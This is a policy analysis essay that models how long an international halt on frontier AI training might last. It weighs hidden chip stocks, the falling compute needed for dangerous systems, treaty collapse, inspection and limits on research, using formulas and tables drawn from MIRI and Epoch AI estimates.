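Another difference is that AI can speed up AI research, while an unfinished bomb does not help its designers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Such systems are easy to copy and harder to find than a team of scientists. But monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely.

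The falling compute requirement shortens the delay as well, because a bomb's need for fissile material is nearly fixed.

Finally, a halt would have to bind the leaders in AI, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not bind the leaders in nuclear weapons. The long delays in Libya and Pakistan therefore probably overstate how long a halt would last. Stopping the leaders would help in one respect, because followers would have no newer models to learn from.

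### The first success

An average describes the typical programme, but the fastest one would end an AI halt. Suppose that five governments each run a covert project that would take 17 years on average, and that each project has a constant hazard. Each then has a 1 in 17 chance of success per year, or about 6 per cent. The hazards add up to 5 in 17, so the average wait for the first success is

*17 ÷ 5 = 3.4 years*

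The general rule is that *n* equal and independent projects cut the average wait to 1/*n* of what a single project would need.

The 3.4-year estimate is probably too short, for two reasons. First, a constant hazard allows a project to succeed in its first few months. If each project instead needed at least three years, as every bomb programme has, and then another 14 on average, the first success would come after 3 + 14 ÷ 5, or 5.8 years. Second, the projects would face many of the same obstacles. If all five were waiting for the same scientific advance, the first success would come no sooner than it would with a single project.

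If one government had hidden 500,000 chips and four others had hidden 1,000 each, the largest project would probably finish first, and the average number of chips would be little help in predicting when. An estimate for AI should therefore start from the largest hidden stock.

### A formula for the delay

The falling compute requirement makes it possible to estimate when a hidden project would have enough chips. Let *R* be the FLOP that a dangerous system would need with today's methods, and *H* the FLOP that a hidden actor can spend in a year. Let *g* be the factor by which the requirement shrinks each year. After *t* years the requirement is *R ÷ g^t*, and the actor can afford it once it has fallen to *H*. That happens after

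*T = ln(R ÷ H) ÷ ln(g)*

years. If *H* is already as large as *R*, then *T* is zero. The training run itself would take up to another year.

The draft agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. If the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, then

*H = 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year*

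Using 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, the same chips would provide about 5 × 10^23. That would shorten *T* by ten months if *g* is 3.

Nobody knows *R*. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls the draft agreement's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP a gamble that runs within that limit are too small to produce superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest training runs to date at over 10^26 FLOP and their growth at about fivefold a year. At that rate, developers starting from 10^26 would reach 10^27 in about a year and a half and 10^29 in a little over four years. The table uses 10^27 and 10^29 FLOP as values of *R* and gives *T* in years.

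| Hidden chips (H100s) | FLOP a year | *R* | *g* = 10 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 × 10^23 | 10^27 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 32 |
| 16 | 2 × 10^23 | 10^29 | 5.7 | 11.9 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 7.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 10^29 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 25 |
| 500,000 | 6 × 10^27 | 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500,000 | 6 × 10^27 | 10^29 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 10.5 |

With 500,000 hidden chips and an *R* of 10^27, the project could start at once and finish the training run in about two months. The halt would fail almost immediately, no matter how slowly methods improved afterwards.

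The rows for 16 chips instead give the date after which anyone with about $500,000 of hardware could train a dangerous system without having to hide the chips, because the agreement lets people keep a cluster of that size unmonitored. Governments could lower the limit, but MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters of even 16 H100s.

A tenfold error in *R* or *H* changes *T* by one year if *g* is 10, by about two years if *g* is 3, and by nearly nine if *g* is 1.3.

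The formula can also include wear. If a project loses 9 per cent of its chips each year and cannot replace them, *g* becomes 0.91 × *g*. Wear makes a large difference only if methods improve slowly. For 10,000 chips and an *R* of 10^29, it lengthens *T* from 6.1 years to 6.6 if *g* is 3, but from 25 years to 40 if *g* is 1.3.

Waiting to begin the halt has the opposite effect. During each year of waiting, the requirement falls by a factor of *g* and, at the 2025 rate, the hidden stock triples. If *g* is 3, each year of waiting shortens *T* by two years. Because the halt also starts a year later, the hidden project succeeds one year earlier than it otherwise would.

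### How fast the requirement falls

Estimates of *g* vary widely. The threefold yearly fall that the draft agreement relies on comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. The study covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) used newer models and found a sixfold fall by its main method. A second method, which looked for models that matched an earlier model's ability with less computation, gave a median of about ten, with individual results from 2 to 400.

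In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher reports much faster progress. Scher combined estimates of models' training computation with their scores on an index of ten tests. For each level of ability, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and fitted a line to show how fast the minimum fell. The median across all levels was a 16-fold fall each year, while an average weighted towards levels with better data was about 57-fold.

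For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model took about a tenth of the computation to train and scored higher, which corresponds to a fall of about 40-fold a year in the computation needed to reach a given score.

The method always selects the model with the lowest computation, so an underestimate for one model can set the trend, and at one level of ability the method gave a 30,000-fold fall per year. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two unusually wasteful models had produced the high figures. Scher removed both and got a median of 16 and an average of 44, and the critic withdrew the claim.

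Another objection is that developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests that such studies use. Newer models also reason at length before answering, so using them takes more computation, which offsets part of the reduction in training. Scher's overall estimate was 20, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys these and other studies and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. The table shows what the estimates imply for 16 H100s if *R* is 10^27.

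| Estimate | *g* | Range | *T* in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5–64 | 7.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 | 2–50 | 4.7 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2–50 | 3.7 |
| MIRI, median of ability levels | 16 | none given | 3.1 |
| MIRI, overall estimate | 20 | 2–200 | 2.8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 57 | none given | 2.1 |

Epoch AI's range alone runs from about 12 years at *g* = 2 to about two at *g* = 50.

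The highest figures are probably too high for a halt. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers find ways to match an existing model's abilities with less computation. They can do this partly by training on the stronger model's answers. An early case mentioned by Epoch AI is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training computation. During a successful halt there would be no dangerous model to learn from. How soon someone could build the first one would depend on how quickly better methods improve the most capable models, and that rate is harder to measure and may be slower. If someone did build a dangerous model and its answers or parameters leaked, others could then follow at the catch-up rate.

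### Whether research limits could slow the fall

The past rate might not continue if governments restrict research. Barnett thinks they would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

If research slows to a share *p* of its former pace, the yearly factor falls from *g* to *g^p*, and *T* becomes *T ÷ p*. MIRI's post on covert projects guesses that progress in algorithms might fall to about 33 per cent of its current rate (*p* ≈ 0.33) if the top 500 researchers stopped working on the most advanced AI. That would triple *T*. For 16 H100s and an *R* of 10^27, *T* would rise from 3.7 years to 11 if *g* is now 10, and from 7.7 to 23 if *g* is now 3.

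Scher expects a larger drop in effort. If governments made such research a crime, total effort might fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw. Scher calls this figure speculative. The pace of progress would probably fall less than effort, since the remaining researchers would pursue the most promising ideas. If the pace follows the square root of effort, as Gan assumes for research computing, cutting effort to 10 per cent would leave 32 per cent of the pace, and cutting it to 1 per cent would leave 10 per cent.

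The table's slowest case, *g* = 1.3, would therefore require deep cuts in research effort. If *g* is now 3, research would have to slow to 24 per cent of its current pace, which on the square-root assumption means cutting effort to about 6 per cent of its current level. If *g* is now 10, effort would have to fall to just over 1 per cent, close to the lowest level that Scher considers likely.

Limits on chips might slow research even if no ideas are banned, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. An earlier study by Barnett looked at the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents, and about two-thirds with less than 16. From this, MIRI estimates that the chip limits alone would stop only about a third of innovation.

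Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to expect more. They argue that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, and from finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. In the experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of *g* comes from using such methods at ever larger scale, a cap on training runs would lower *g* by itself.

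The experiments are a weak basis for predicting the effect of a cap. None used more than 10^18 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI adds that models had recently improved for a year with little growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better training data. A covert project could keep improving its data under a cap.

Inspectors would also find research harder to verify than chips. Scher lists 28 possible methods, including rewards for whistleblowers, auditors stationed inside AI companies and automatic review of their code. Some have precedents, such as the full-time inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The draft agreement's list of approved methods would keep covert researchers from testing new ideas on monitored chips in runs above 10^22 FLOP.

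These methods mostly assume that people do the research. If AI systems can do it, monitoring a few hundred experts achieves much less. Epoch AI's survey gives about a 15 per cent chance that progress would reach roughly five orders of magnitude in a year once AI had automated the research. At that rate, even 16 H100s would close the gap to 10^27 FLOP in about nine months. But the survey says a shortage of computation would probably prevent such a jump, and a covert project would have far less of it than today's companies.

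### Adding treaty lifespan and detection

A halt could also end because governments abandon it, and inspectors could stop a covert project before it succeeds. A simple calculation combines these possibilities:

- The agreement has a 5.4 per cent yearly chance of collapse, the rate of the four great-power arms treaties, which gives it a median life of 13 years.
- One covert project has 10,000 H100s, about the size at which detection becomes unreliable.
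- Each year, inspectors have a fixed chance of finding the project and stopping it for good.
- The halt ends in any case once 16 H100s are enough, because too many people could then build a dangerous system.

The table gives the median length of the halt in years. The 30 per cent chance of detection is only an illustration, because nobody has yet searched the world for hidden AI chips.

| *R* | *g* | No detection | 30% chance of detection a year | Certain detection |
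|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 10^27 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| 10^27 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 11 | 13 |
| 10^29 | 10 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 10^29 | 3 | 6.1 | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| 10^29 | 1.3 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The rate at which the compute requirement falls has the largest effect on how long the halt lasts. If *g* stays at 10, the halt lasts less than six years even when inspectors are certain to find the covert project. If research limits bring *g* down to 1.3, the halt lasts about eight years or more even when inspectors never find the project.

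How long governments keep the agreement matters mainly once *g* has fallen. With *g* at 1.3 and *R* at 10^29, halving the yearly chance of collapse would double the median from 13 years to about 26. With *g* at 10 and *R* at 10^27, halving that chance would add nothing, because the covert project would succeed within a year.

The number of hidden chips can matter more than all of this. If the project had 500,000 chips and *R* were 10^27, it would have enough computation on the first day, and research limits would come too late. Inspectors would therefore have to find the largest hidden clusters at the start of the halt. Research limits would then determine how long the halt could last.

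The halt also lasts longer than the delay it causes, because developers would have needed some time to build a dangerous system without an agreement. Suppose the largest training runs use 10^26 FLOP at the start of the halt and would otherwise keep growing fivefold a year. If *g* is 3, developers without a halt would reach the equivalent of 10^29 FLOP with today's methods in about two and a half years, so a halt of 9.6 years would delay the first dangerous system by about seven years. If *R* is 10^27, they would need about ten months without a halt, and a halt of 1.9 years would delay the system by only about one year.
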